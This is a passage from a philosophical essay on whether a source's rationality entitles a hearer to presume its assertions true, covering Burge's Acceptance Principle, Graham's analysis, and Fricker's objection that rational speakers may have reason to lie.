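# Does a Source's Rationality Entitle Us to Presume That Its Assertions Are True?

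## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

The epistemology of testimony is the part of the theory of knowledge that studies the beliefs people form from what others tell them. People learn from others how the blood circulates and when the next train leaves, and they could check only a small part of what they learn this way for themselves. Philosophers disagree about what makes such beliefs reasonable. In his 1993 paper "Content Preservation", Tyler Burge proposed that a hearer may presume an intelligible statement true, because intelligible statements come from rational beings and rational beings are, other things equal, sources of truth. Critics, including Elizabeth Fricker, have replied that a perfectly rational speaker may have good reason to lie.

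Peter Graham's *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (2016) starts from an everyday conversation. Someone asks a stranger where she grew up, and she says Spokane. He has never heard of it, so she tells him it is in Washington State. He asks if that means it rains all the time, and she says no, Spokane's weather is nothing like Seattle's. He has no particular evidence that she is trustworthy or that she is untrustworthy, and he believes her. What, if anything, entitles him to believe her?

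Philosophers like to use strangers as examples here because the hearer has little evidence beyond what the stranger says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) describes a set of core cases with one speaker and one sentence, where the speaker has no special expertise and no professional duty to be accurate, and the hearer knows nothing in particular about her. These conditions exclude other reasons to believe her, since a second speaker could corroborate the first and a professional might lose her job over a falsehood. The hearer has only her word, and he has no practical way to check whether she is lying or mistaken. Real conversations usually give the hearer more evidence. A person asking for directions notices fairly quickly whether the other is a local, and Graham's stranger makes three statements that are consistent with one another,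 although a liar could easily do the same.

### The terms, applied to the stranger

The stranger makes an assertion, or what Burge calls a "presentation-as-true". He uses the phrase broadly, to cover telling, reporting, claiming, insisting and the like. It excludes guesses and suggestions, since people do not typically use them to express beliefs. It also excludes some ways of getting someone to believe something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an example from Kant, in which a man with no travel plans packs a suitcase in front of you so that you will think he is leaving. He has given you misleading evidence, but he has not invited you to take his word for anything. If he had said "I am leaving town", he would have given his word and taken on responsibility for the truth of what he said. Similarly, a stranger who merely wore a Spokane baseball cap would have given the hearer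 a clue but no testimony.

The hearer forms two beliefs from the exchange. The first, that she said she grew up in Spokane, is a matter of understanding her. The second is that she did grow up there. Philosophers call this further step acceptance, and it is the step in dispute.

A belief needs warrant, which is Burge's term for whatever makes it a good route to truth. On his account, as Graham sets it out, a warranted belief can still be false, but it cannot result from malfunction or distraction, and the ability that produces it must be reliable in normal conditions. These are roughly the conditions that explain how people came to have the ability at all. Similarly, we judge a heart by how it pumps inside an animal, and its failure to pump outside one doesn't count against it.

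Warrant comes in two kinds, justification and entitlement. Suppose the hearer spots a Spokane school sticker on the stranger's bag and reasons that people who carry such things mostly grew up nearby. He then has a justification, a warrant made up of reasons he relies on. Someone who sees a red ball roll past and believes that a red ball is rolling past does not argue from premises about her eyesight, but her belief is still warranted. Burge says she has an entitlement, a warrant that does not consist in reasons. In 1993 he distinguished the two by whether the believer had access to the reasons. Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, explains that Burge later dropped access and asked only whether reasons were at work in the belief. The distinction matters to Burge because he thinks philosophers ask too much of ordinary believers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's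 *Tyler Burge* describes his career-long resistance to "hyper-intellectualization", which in epistemology is the demand that people be able to prove, or at least argue well, that their beliefs are warranted.

Both kinds of warrant are subject to defeaters, which are reasons that cancel a warrant or at least weaken it. The hearer gains a defeater if, for example, an old friend walks up and reminisces with the stranger about their childhood in Ohio.

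A truthful source has to be competent, which means having mostly true beliefs on the matter, and sincere, which means asserting what she believes. In the Spokane case, the truth of the speaker's claim about where she grew up depends almost entirely on her sincerity, since hardly anyone is wrong about that. The truth of her remark about the weather depends more on her competence, because she has little reason to lie about rain, but people do misjudge the climate of their home town.

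### Default trust or evidence first

Burge's answer to the Spokane question is the Acceptance Principle. In Graham's wording, a person "is entitled to accept a proposition that is presented as true", provided that it "is intelligible to him or her", "unless there are stronger reasons not to". So the hearer may believe the stranger by default. He does not have to know the Principle or argue from it, and it applies equally to a small child who believes her mother. But it is only a starting point, and Burge wonders, admitting to some hyperbole, whether it ever settles the matter for anyone over the age of eleven. Discussing a similar default rule, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that it threatens to become empty if nothing limits what counts as a reason to object. Burge's Principle has content only because mere ignorance about the speaker does not count as a "stronger reason".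 If it did, the Principle would not entitle the hearer to believe a stranger by default.

Thomas Reid, the Scottish philosopher, defended default trust in 1764, and his best evidence was the trust of children. He argued that if people trusted others because experience had taught them to, trust would start out weak and grow with experience. Instead it starts out strong, because it is a gift of nature, and so "it will be strongest in childhood, and limited and restrained by experience" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*). Reid added that a child who waited for proof of each speaker's honesty could never learn anything, because she could not find reasons for a thousandth of what adults tell her. This is a persuasive account of how belief in testimony starts, but it does less to show that an adult's trust needs no support from the experience she has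 since gained. Reid also distinguished testimony from perception, because believing testimony involves relying on a person's authority and believing our senses does not.

David Hume had taken the opposite view in 1748. Our confidence in testimony, he wrote, comes from "no other principle than our observation of the veracity of human testimony", together with the usual match between reports and facts. Believing the stranger then requires reasoning. She is telling me that she grew up in Spokane; people like her have generally been reliable when they told me, or others, this sort of thing; so she is probably reliable now; so she probably did grow up there. A hearer with no evidence that such people are reliable should suspend judgement, but a Humean can point to a lot of evidence that any adult has picked up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions, for example, that testimony mostly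 turns out true and that people only occasionally have a motive to lie. A hearer who uses this evidence may well end up believing the stranger too, though he and Reid's hearer would differ over why the belief is reasonable.

Tony Coady named the two positions in 1973. Reductionism holds that belief in testimony needs support from other evidence, so its warrant ultimately comes from perception, memory and inference. Anti-reductionism holds that such belief has a default warrant of its own. Burge is one of the first recent anti-reductionists. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers now hold anything close to Hume's full reductionism. Many who side with him require something weaker, such as some positive reason to think the speaker reliable or, in Fricker's case, that the hearer watch for signs of untrustworthiness.

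### Three claims that are easy to run together

In "Content Preservation" Burge defended the Acceptance Principle alongside two further claims, and Graham separates them:

1. The Acceptance Principle is true.
2. The Principle has an a priori basis in the nature of reason. Call this the rational-basis claim.
3. Some of the beliefs people gain from testimony are themselves warranted a priori.

A warrant is a priori if its force does not come from sense experience. Burge allows that someone can have an a priori warrant for a complicated piece of mathematics and still be wrong. He also allows that ordinary empirical evidence can overturn the warrant, such as evidence that she was exhausted when she did the calculation.

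Most writers on testimony argue about whether the Principle is true, and most of Burge's critics have attacked his claim about a priori beliefs. The rational-basis claim has had less attention, but it determines whether the stranger's rationality is what entitles the hearer to believe her.

The claim about a priori beliefs is the strangest of the three, and Burge no longer holds it. Graham illustrates it with a woman, Sally, who knows a priori that 65,537 is a prime number and tells Rick, who has no other grounds for believing it. In 1993 Burge would have said that Rick now knows it a priori too. Rick had to hear her say it, but Burge thought that hearing might only trigger Rick's understanding, just as a diagram on a blackboard helps a student follow a proof without being part of the evidence for the theorem.

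By 2011 Burge had decided that the comparison fails. When a student understands a theorem, her warrant comes from her own understanding, even if the teacher drew the diagram badly or meant something else by it. Rick, however, has to get Sally's words right. If he hears "65,535", he will believe something false, since that number is divisible by five. His warrant therefore depends partly on perceiving her words correctly, which makes it partly empirical. Burge now says that the warrant for believing what others say is always empirical, though "barely" so. He still thinks there could be creatures who pass assertions directly into one another's minds, without sound or sight, and that their warrant might be a priori, but human beings do not communicate that way.

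Giving this up did not commit him to giving up the rational-basis claim, which he has kept, according to Graham. A general principle can hold a priori although every use of it depends on the senses. Even if someone proved by pure reflection that perceivers may trust their eyes, that proof would not make anyone's visual beliefs a priori.

The Principle can also be true while the rational-basis claim is false. Graham draws a comparison with Kant, who assumed that some actions are right and others wrong, and then tried to ground morality in the nature of reason. A reader can agree that killing is wrong and still think that the grounding fails. Whether one can accept the Principle without the rational-basis claim depends on one's wider theory of knowledge. Roderick Chisholm and Robert Audi treat all principles about when belief is reasonable as a priori, so for them the Principle, which neither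 accepts, could only be true a priori. Alvin Goldman thinks that reflection tells us to look for ways of forming beliefs that reliably produce true ones, and that cognitive scientists then have to find out which ways those are. If accepting what people say turned out to be one of them, the Principle would be true as a matter of empirical fact. Graham himself grants the Principle but doubts that Burge has found its basis in reason.

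How widely the presumption applies depends on why the Principle is true. Burge's argument is meant to cover any rational source, and Graham notes that on this view it makes no difference whether the speaker is a human, a Martian or an intelligent blob. If people are instead reliably truthful because of contingent facts about human social life, a hearer can rely on the presumption where those facts hold but would need a further argument to apply it elsewhere.

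### Why a lie does not cancel the presumption

Graham shows that, at least on Burge's account of warrant, the fact that people lie does not by itself refute the Principle. Suppose the stranger is an honest person who, just this once, makes up a home town. The hearer's belief is false, so he lacks knowledge. But he formed the belief in the same way as his many true ones, and it is still warranted for the same reason that a belief based on an optical illusion is.

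Suppose instead that she lies to everyone, all the time. Then the hearer has left normal conditions without noticing. He keeps his entitlement until he gets some reason to suspect her, because it requires that he be functioning properly and that his way of forming beliefs be reliable in normal conditions, but not that he be in those conditions now.

This makes the presumption very durable, perhaps suspiciously so, because a defender can set aside any run of liars as abnormal, and Burge does not specify the normal conditions in detail. Graham takes them to be the conditions in which the human language faculty evolved and those in which each person learned to speak, which means the Principle could be shown to be false. We cannot infer from the Principle how often people tell the truth in a given city or year, and normal conditions may be rarer than we suppose. But anyone who accepts it, along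 with Burge's account of warrant, must also accept that speakers in normal conditions are reliably competent and sincere. Graham agrees with Burge about this but asks why it is so, and in particular whether it follows from what reason is, as Burge thinks, or from facts about human society that could have been otherwise.

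## Setting out Burge's argument from intelligible message to truthful source

Burge thinks the hearer may believe the stranger from Spokane by default because of what reason is. In Graham's summary, the argument has three steps:

1. An intelligible assertion is a sign of a rational source.
2. A rational source is a sign of truth.
3. So an intelligible assertion is a sign of truth.

A sign in this sense can mislead, and Burge claims only that it points to truth when other things are equal. The hearer does not have to work through the steps. Endre Begby explains in a review of *Cognition through Understanding*, a volume of Burge's papers, that people believe what others tell them "instinctively". Philosophers are the ones who look for a justification in the connections between rationality, communication and truth.

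By 2011 Burge was recommending other grounds for accepting the Principle. He wrote that the best grounds come from reflecting on how people actually learn from one another and from not asking too much of ordinary believers. On this account, the three steps give the "underlying rationale" of a principle we already have reason to accept. Burge credits Fricker with prompting him to frame the argument this way.

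### From intelligible to rational

The stranger says that Spokane's weather is nothing like Seattle's, and the hearer understands her. According to Burge, expressing that thought requires beliefs and intentions, which in turn require a good deal of contact with the world. Her beliefs and intentions must also follow norms for gathering information, drawing inferences and acting, though Burge allows for some failures. It would be hard to say that she believed anything if her observations never changed her thoughts and her thoughts never affected her actions. So her remark is a sign that she forms beliefs and intentions by using reasons, which makes her a rational source.

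Burge takes this connection to be a priori. We had to learn from experience that smoke is a sign of fire, but he thinks we can see that meaningful speech is a sign of a rational speaker by considering what meaning, belief and intention are. The sign is still fallible, since a parrot can produce a good English sentence about the weather and someone in the next room may take it for an assertion. Graham points out that such cases do not refute Burge, who claims only that intelligibility and rational backing go together in normal conditions. Even in normal conditions, an apparent assertion may be an illusion.

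Clocks are a harder case for Burge's argument. In *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*, Christensen and Kornblith (1997) compare Ben learning from Mary that it is three o'clock with Ben learning it by looking at a clock. Either way, he perceives a conventional representation of the time and forms his belief without conscious inference. Burge had said that the relation between words and their subject matter is not an ordinary causal one, because it "involves a mind". Christensen and Kornblith reply that he has given no reason to think minds stand outside the causal order to which clocks belong.

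They were attacking Burge's claim that some beliefs from testimony are a priori, which he later gave up. But the clock is also a problem for the step from intelligible to rational, since Ben can understand the clock face and the clock has no beliefs. Burge could answer that his argument requires only some rational source, and that people devised the numerals and built the clock. This seems right to me about clocks, but it means the rational source produces the message only indirectly.

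The truth of the message then depends on the gears as well as on anyone's reason, and the same complication will arise for machines that compose their own sentences.

### From rational to true

Burge supports the step from rationality to truth by claiming that something counts as an epistemic reason for a belief only if it gives some support for taking the belief to be true. A dark sky is a reason to believe that it will rain, but a farmer's need for rain is not. A being that uses reasons therefore relies on things that are "guides to truth" by their nature, and Burge concludes that the being is itself a guide to truth, other things equal.

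Burge's notion of rationality includes more than skill at logic. Christensen and Kornblith quote his phrase "rational sources, or resources for reason", which covers memory, perception and other people's testimony. As Graham explains it, a rational source has these abilities, uses them to guide its thought and action, and corrects its mistakes with them, so it should have mostly true beliefs.

But the hearer needs the stranger's assertions to be true, and mostly true beliefs do not guarantee that. The stranger has countless true beliefs that she will never mention, such as that the floor will hold her weight, and she might talk mainly about the subjects she knows least about. Also, when one thing is a sign of a second, and the second is a sign of a third, the first need not be a sign of the third. Being a penguin is a sure sign of being a bird, and being a bird is a good sign of being able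 to fly, but penguins cannot fly. Burge's conclusion follows only if rational sources are reliable in what they assert.

Burge makes two claims that would close this gap. He says that a rational person, exercising reason, would not make assertions about matters on which she is not competent. He also says that her sincerity follows, prima facie, from her rationality, although he recognises that lying is sometimes rational. The claim about competence is a strong one, because someone can reason well from poor information without knowing that it is poor. She has reason to stay quiet only where she has some ground to doubt herself.

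Burge intends his argument to hold for any rational source, human or not. He therefore can't appeal to how human communities punish liars or reward experts, or to anything else that happens to be true of humans. Each premise has to hold even when the hearer knows only that the source has said something intelligible.

### Functions, norms and normal conditions

The argument is supposed to end in an entitlement, so it also depends on what an entitlement is. Burge's account begins with functions. Anything that has a function, he argues, is subject to standards for how well it is doing at fulfilling that function, and he calls these standards natural norms. They are more like standards of health than like the instructions in a recipe, because they apply to creatures that could never think about them. Graham's example is a tick looking for blood, to which we can apply all four of the norms that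 Burge distinguishes:

- **Success:** the tick reaches a source of blood.
- **Normal functioning:** the tick does as well as it can with its resources and circumstances, and is not diseased or overloaded.
- **Reliability:** the tick's way of looking for blood generally works.
- **Normal functioning with reliability:** the tick is working properly now, and its way of looking for blood generally works.

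A healthy tick with a good method can still go hungry, if for example the dog walks off at the wrong moment.

Burge then argues that beliefs have the function of being true and that the capacities which produce beliefs have the function of producing true ones. He does not mean biological functions, which concern an organism's needs, since nature, as he puts it, "does not care" about truth. If these capacities have truth as their function, the standards that apply to them are standards for getting at the truth, and so belong to the theory of knowledge.

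Entitlement must correspond to one of the four norms. An entitled belief can be false, but it cannot come from malfunction or an unreliable capacity, so Burge identifies entitlement with normal functioning together with reliability.

The reliability has to hold in normal conditions, whereas many philosophers who tie warrant to reliability would look at the believer's current conditions. For vision, normal conditions are the surroundings in which visual states came to represent what they do, over the evolution of the species and the life of the individual. For speech, we assess the hearer's trust in the stranger partly by how well such trust worked among the people who taught the hearer to talk, even if the hearer now lives among swindlers.

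With this account in place, Graham can restate the argument more exactly:

1. In normal conditions, intelligible assertions reliably come from rational sources.
2. In normal conditions, rational sources that are functioning normally are reliably competent and sincere.
3. So in normal conditions, intelligible assertions are reliably true.
4. So hearers who understand assertions and accept them reliably form true beliefs in normal conditions.
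5. So hearers are entitled to accept the assertions they understand, unless there are stronger reasons not to.

Burge takes every line of the argument to be a priori. A reader who already accepts the Principle and this account of warrant must also accept line 3, but need not accept Burge's explanation of it. That explanation has to come from his claims about rational sources.

### How the account handles deception

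The table applies the account to five hearers. None has any reason for suspicion, and each relies on a capacity that is reliable in normal conditions.

| Case | Is the belief true? | Is the hearer functioning normally? | Are conditions normal? | Is the hearer entitled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An honest stranger tells the truth | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An honest stranger lies just once | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
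| The stranger is a habitual liar | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The hearer is a brain in a vat | Usually not | Yes | No | Yes |
| The hearer is too distracted to follow | Perhaps | No | Yes | No |

A hearer who believes a single lie makes what Burge calls a brute error, one that does not come from any fault or malfunction in the person who makes it. In Begby's example, a cleverly placed mirror leads someone to believe that an apple is in front of him when it is behind him.

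Graham assumes that acceptance is reliable in normal conditions, which requires speakers in those conditions to be reliably sincere. He therefore counts the habitual liar as a departure from normal conditions. Because this classification follows from the Principle and the account of warrant, it would be circular to offer it as evidence that speakers are honest.

Philosophers imagine a brain in a vat, kept alive and fed signals that make its experiences just like those of a person leading an ordinary life. It seems to hear a stranger say that she grew up in Spokane, but there is no stranger. Graham says that the brain's belief can still be warranted. Malmgren (2013), in *A Priori Testimony Revisited*, finds the same consequence in Burge's description of what a hearer needs. The hearer needs one entitlement to rely on his understanding and another to rely on his source's rationality, and he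 has both unless an undefeated reason counts against them. A vivid enough hallucination of someone speaking can therefore give him a warrant.

This is less generous than it sounds, because knowledge requires more than warrant. As Malmgren explains, the hearer knows what he has heard only if a real source asserted it and he understood her correctly. Someone earlier in the chain must also have known it by some means other than testimony. The warrant is also easy to lose. In another of Christensen and Kornblith's examples, Mary tells Ben that there is a stop sign on the corner, and evidence that he only hallucinated her telling him then undermines his justification. The brain in the vat keeps its warrant only because it never gets such evidence.

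Graham notes that Alvin Goldman and Ernest Sosa, like Burge, tie warrant to reliability and allow that a brain in a vat can have warrant. They require that the way it forms beliefs be reliable in the actual world. On Burge's account, the verdict is easiest to defend for a brain taken from an ordinary adult, since it acquired its abilities in ordinary conditions. It is less clear whether a brain that has always been in a vat can have warrant.

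### Are a rational speaker's beliefs reliable?

Even if rational speakers always say what they believe, the hearer still needs those beliefs to be mostly true. Graham argues that Burge can no longer establish a priori that they are.

The difficulty starts from the comparison between testimony and memory that gave Burge's *Content Preservation* (1993) its title. Burge begins with Descartes, who held that a long deduction from evident premises gives demonstrative knowledge, although it is more open to error than immediate insight. Nobody can keep every line of a long proof in mind at once, so a mathematician has to rely on her memory of the earlier lines. In Burge's view, her memory keeps the earlier results available with whatever warrant they already had, without adding to the proof. Malmgren (2006), in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, quotes his definition of such a "purely preservative"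 process, which "adds no force to a justification or entitlement".

Burge thought that communication similarly preserves beliefs as they pass from one person to another. Casullo argues in *Testimony and A Priori Knowledge* (2012) that Burge should give up the analogy. Graham accepts it for the sake of argument and uses it against Burge, drawing on a distinction from Goldman.

A process is conditionally reliable if it produces mostly true beliefs when the beliefs it starts from are mostly true. Memory is conditionally reliable. If a woman learned her geography from a bad atlas, an excellent memory will preserve her mistakes. Deduction is conditionally reliable too, since false premises tend to lead to false conclusions. A process is unconditionally reliable if its reliability does not depend on the truth of any beliefs that go into it. Perception, if it is reliable, is unconditionally reliable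 because it does not start from beliefs. Introspection also counts, even though it may take beliefs as inputs. Someone can correctly introspect that she believes it is raining whether or not it is.

If testimony works like memory, it is only conditionally reliable. However sincere and careful speakers are, hearers will form mostly true beliefs only if the speakers' own beliefs are mostly true. Suppose testimony passes on speakers' beliefs intact 95% of the time and is equally likely to distort true and false ones. If 90% of the beliefs that speakers pass on are true, at least 85% of the hearers' new beliefs will be true. If only 40% are true, at most 43% of the new beliefs will be, even if every distortion happens to produce a true belief.

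On Burge's view, a hearer gets his own entitlement from understanding a speaker, even when she had no warrant for her belief. Burge therefore can't avoid the problem by saying that the hearer inherits the speaker's warrant. Entitlement requires reliability, so beliefs formed through such understanding must be reliably true in normal conditions. If the Principle has a wholly a priori basis, the reliability of speakers' beliefs must be a priori too.

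Much of what people tell each other rests at least partly on perception. The stranger knows about Spokane's weather because she has experienced it. Burge gives "zebras are larger than red poppies" as one example of an assertion that a hearer can understand through his knowledge of language alone, and Malmgren repeats it. But nobody would know that this is true if nobody had ever seen a zebra. So if perception is not reliable a priori, it is hard to see how testimony that depends on it could be.

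In the 1990s Burge held that perception is necessarily reliable in normal circumstances, because a perceptual system must have formed in an environment that makes it reliable. This fits with his anti-individualism, which Silins describes in *Explaining Perceptual Entitlement* as the view that perceptual states represent what they do because of their relations to the environment. If a visual state represents red partly because of its connection with red things, it may seem to follow that the state must usually represent them accurately.

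By 2003, in "Perceptual Entitlement", Burge had rejected that conclusion. He still held that perceptual states require a pattern of interaction with the environment, and that a perceptual system must have some accurate states. But a system can have some accurate states and still be wrong most of the time. Neither he nor Graham doubts that human perception is reliable, but they deny that its reliability follows from its being perception.

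Burge acknowledges what this means for testimony in a footnote to his 2011 Postscript. He says that rationality itself is a priori a reliable route to getting things right, but that some of the resources it relies on, including perception, are not necessarily reliable even in normal conditions. He then asks whether a rational being that relies on perceptual beliefs, but can use reason to correct them, has the reliability that entitlement requires, and calls this "the complex and deep issue". Graham replies that Burge must settle this very issue to establish the Principle a priori.

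The appeal to correction has some force. A stick in water looks bent, but a person can run her hand along it and find that it is straight, and reason tells her that it can't be both. She needs her sense of touch to find the mistake, however. Reason can show that two perceptions conflict, and it can help her decide between them if she has other perceptions that are mostly right. If her senses all erred in the same direction, reason might have no conflict to detect. The ability to correct errors can make fairly good perception better, but Burge would need a further argument to show, without appealing to experience, that it makes perception good enough.

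Burge might instead define a rational source as one whose perception is reliable. Graham's exposition comes close to this when it describes rational sources as having warranted beliefs from all their abilities, including perception. This definition would make the step from rational to true easier, but it would move the gap in the argument to the step from intelligible to rational. An intelligible remark would have to be a sign that the speaker has reliable senses, and Burge's later view of perception seems to allow for a being that perceives, reasons and talks intelligibly without them.

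Burge's remaining a priori claim about competence is conditional: if a rational being's perception is reliable, its reasoning will tend to lead it from true beliefs to other true beliefs. He can claim more when the speaker's belief depends mainly on her reasoning and little on perception, as when Sally works out that 65,537 is prime. But the Acceptance Principle also covers assertions that depend on perception, such as remarks about zebras.

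For human speakers, we can supply the missing premise from experience, since we know that people see and hear fairly well. The hearer who believes the stranger from Spokane is still entitled to do so, because his entitlement never depended on his knowing the argument. But the basis of the Principle is then partly empirical, so Burge can no longer apply it to a being merely because that being is rational. If a Martian tells us in clear English what lies over the next hill, its message may be a sign that it can reason, but doesn't establish that Martians see reliably, even on Mars.

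## Testing the step from rational to truthful: Fricker's objection

Suppose Martians have excellent eyesight. A Martian who knows what is over the next hill may still have a reason to tell us something false.

Burge himself saw the difficulty. In a passage from "Content Preservation" that Graham quotes, he asks "why should rationality, especially in another person, be a sign of truth?", given that it can be in a rational person's interest to lie. Paul Faulkner builds a sceptical argument on the same fact in his doctoral thesis, *Conspiracies and Lyes* (1998). He stresses that testimony differs from perception and memory in one basic way, which is that it can be rational for a speaker not to express what she believes, whereas perception involves no motive to mislead.

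In "Martians and Meetings" (2006), Elizabeth Fricker objects to a single step of Burge's argument. She presents this objection as a long preamble to her better-known complaint, that the presumption has no use in ordinary human life, but the objection bears more directly on whether the argument works. Batoon (2024), in *Unified Agency, Rational Lies, and the Murderers at the Door*, reports the objection in detail and defends Burge against it.

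### Three stages and one word

As Batoon reports her reading, Fricker takes Burge to be offering the hearer a chain of presumptions. Someone receives what seems to be a message. She may then presume:

1. that it really is a message, an attempt to communicate information by asserting something;
2. hence that its sender is rational;
3. hence that its sender is a "source of truth".

Fricker grants the second stage, as long as "rational" is meant in an undemanding sense. She objects that the third stage follows only if "rational" is meant in a much more demanding sense. This is the fallacy of equivocation, in which an argument seems to work only because a word changes its meaning partway through. For example, someone might argue that a prisoner with nothing to do this afternoon is free this afternoon, that anyone who is free this afternoon can go to the beach, and that the prisoner can therefore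 go to the beach. Each premise is true in some sense of "free", but no single sense makes both premises true.

Fricker thinks the meaning of "rational" shifts in the same way. At the second stage, it describes anyone who has beliefs and desires and acts on them. By the third, it describes something like a "wholly impartial and disinterested speaker only of the truth", a phrase of hers that Burge quotes in his reply.

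### What thin rationality requires

Fricker calls the undemanding sense "thin", and Batoon identifies it with the Bayesian account of rationality. A thinly rational person believes each thing as strongly as her total evidence supports it, and she does whatever has the highest expected utility. Expected utility is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is.

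Batoon illustrates payoffs with a card game. Bianca calls the colour of a card that Aisha has drawn from an ordinary pack, and she wins 3 dollars if she is right and loses 3 if she is wrong. Half the cards are black, so calling black has an expected payoff of (0.5 × 3) − (0.5 × 3) = 0, and so does calling red. Now suppose Bianca glimpses the card and becomes 80% sure it is black. Calling black is then worth (0.8 × 3) − (0.2 × 3) = 1.80 dollars and calling red is worth −1.80, so she should call black.

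The payoffs can include anything the person cares about, such as money, revenge or the welfare of a friend, and the rule for action applies whatever her aims are.

This definition may be more exact than anything Fricker committed herself to. The talk of payoffs is Batoon's. Batoon quotes Fricker as saying only that, in the thin sense, "an event's being rational does indeed entail that its agent is rational". But her objection doesn't depend on the mathematics. It requires a sense of "rational" that applies to anyone with beliefs and desires and leaves open what the person wants. Expected utility is a convenient way to make such a sense precise.

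Fricker introduces the thin sense by referring to Donald Davidson, an American philosopher who held that beliefs, desires and plans are by nature subject to rational standards. Suppose a woman picks up an umbrella on her way out. We explain this by saying that she thinks it will rain and wants to stay dry, and the explanation works because taking an umbrella makes sense given that belief and desire. She might forget the umbrella one day, but if nothing she did ever fitted the beliefs and desires we ascribed to her, we would have no grounds for saying that she had them.

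According to Batoon, philosophers in this tradition also value decision theory because, together with a theory of meaning, it helps them build testable theories of what people believe, want and mean. They take the power of those theories as further support for the idea that beliefs and desires must meet rational standards. Batoon concedes that this reasoning is probably circular and adds that Davidson did not mind.

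If Davidson is right, the second stage is fairly secure, because any being with the beliefs and intentions that an assertion expresses must be at least roughly rational in the thin sense. Burge relied on a similar thought in his step from intelligible to rational.

### The seller and the gearbox

Lies that a thinly rational person would tell are easy to find. In one of Batoon's examples, a union representative thinks that a proposed contract will not pay her members enough to live on. She most wants a career in the union's international offices, and she believes that telling the members the contract is adequate will help her get one. In another, an applicant who wants to be the only candidate for a job misleads her classmates about who is eligible.

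Putting figures on a case shows what the lie depends on. A man is selling a car with a faulty gearbox. If he tells the buyer that the gearbox is sound, he will make 1,000 more than he would from an honest sale. He thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the lie will come out and cost him a penalty of 2,000. Counting the honest sale as 0, lying is worth

1,000 − (0.2 × 2,000) = 600.

So if he cares only about money, thin rationality requires him to lie. More generally, if the chance of detection is *p*, lying is worth 1,000 − 2,000*p*, so it pays whenever *p* is below 0.5. These figures assume that he keeps the 1,000 when he is caught. If he also has to hand it back, lying is worth 400 at the original odds and pays only when *p* is below one in three.

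Making this man better at reasoning would not make him more honest. He would judge more accurately which buyers were least likely to find him out and lie only to them, so those buyers would have fewer clues that he was lying.

Thin rationality doesn't always favour lying, though. A second seller faces the same odds but hates deceiving people so much that she would give up 800 to avoid it. For her the lie is worth 600 − 800 = −200, so she admits the fault. She and the first seller are equally rational in the thin sense and differ only in what they want. A buyer who knows only that a seller is rational can't tell which of the two he has met.

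Even if all owners are equally rational, how much the buyer learns from being told that the gearbox is sound depends on their scruples and on the risk of getting caught. Suppose that 70 out of every 100 such cars have sound gearboxes, and that the owners of those cars all say so. If the other 30 owners all reason like the first seller, all 100 say "sound", and the buyer should remain 70% confident, as he was before anyone spoke. If half of the 30 share the second seller's scruples, only 85 owners say "sound" and 70 of them are telling the truth, so the buyer can be about 82% confident. If the chance of detection rises to 0.6, lying no longer benefits even the selfish owners, and every owner who says "sound" is telling the truth.

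The seller gains from the lie only if the buyer believes it. Malagutti (2023), in *An a priori Shift in Non-Reductionist Accounts of Testimony*, reports that Faulkner's later work makes this point more generally. The hearer wants true beliefs, but the speaker wants to be believed, and she can achieve that without telling the truth. Faulkner treats this as a problem of cooperation, related to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people who each pursue their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Sellers who expect to deal with the same buyers again may have good reason to be honest, but that reason comes from their circumstances.

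Burge might answer that the 1,000 is a special inducement, and that he claimed only that rational sources are truthful when other things are equal. But removing the inducement does not make a thinly rational speaker truthful. Suppose you ask a woman the way to the station, and she doesn't care whether you get there. True and false answers are both worth 0 to her, so the rule for action gives her no reason to choose the true one, or to answer at all. In practice, most people would rather help, and saying what one believes is usually easier than making something up. But those are further facts about people, and Burge wants an argument that would hold for any rational being.

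None of this proves that the buyer was wrong to believe the seller. Batoon's general case against default trust is that it is sometimes fully rational to lie, and if so, hearers do not always have a default warrant. This argument is too quick against Burge, who needs only that speakers be reliably sincere in normal conditions, and they may well be. Fricker's objection is harder for him to answer because, even if speakers are reliably sincere, thin rationality does not explain why.

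### Coherent beliefs that are mostly false

Thin rationality does not guarantee competence either. Batoon points out that someone could believe many false conspiracy theories and still satisfy every Bayesian norm. Suppose a man is 90% sure that a secret society controls his government, and then hears the government deny it. He thinks a denial is 99% likely if the society exists and 90% likely if it doesn't. If he updates as a Bayesian should, his confidence that the society controls his government rises slightly, to about 91%.

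The norms he has followed concern how strongly he holds his beliefs in relation to one another and to new evidence. How far wrong a person can go while fitting his beliefs to his evidence depends on how good that evidence is. A brain in a vat could satisfy the same norms perfectly. As Batoon notes, the classic subjective versions of decision theory set standards only for the internal structure of a person's beliefs, not for how those beliefs relate to their subject matter.

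According to Batoon, Davidson thought that his view also provided the beginnings of an argument against scepticism about the external world. If such an argument succeeds, anyone with beliefs must have a good number of true ones, and competence is less of a problem for Burge. The argument would not help him with sincerity, since the man selling the car already knows about the gearbox.

The two gaps are independent. The table shows four thinly rational sellers who all tell the buyer that the gearbox is sound.

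| The gearbox | The seller's belief | Is his belief correct? | Is he sincere? | Is his assertion true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | It is sound | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Faulty | It is faulty | Yes | No | No |
| Faulty | It is sound | No | Yes | No |
| Sound | It is faulty | No | No | Yes, by luck |

The buyer hears the same intelligible sentence from each of them. He can infer that each has beliefs and intentions, but he can't tell from that which row describes his situation.

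Batoon accepts that thin rationality is compatible with well-judged lying and thinks Burge would probably agree. The dispute is therefore about whether Burge relied on thin rationality.

### Burge's denial, and the evidence for it

Burge answered Fricker in a footnote to his 2011 Postscript, which Batoon quotes: "I deny that two such senses of being rational are at issue". He says he makes no use of the idea of a wholly disinterested truth-teller. He also denies that the rationality that comes with having beliefs is thin, calling it "the full sense of being generically rational", which he distinguishes from being critically rational. Batoon takes critical rationality to be a more demanding capacity, the ability to think about one's own mental states as mental states and to check whether they meet the standards of reason. On Burge's account, generic rationality is still more than thin because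 it includes a function of presenting truth.

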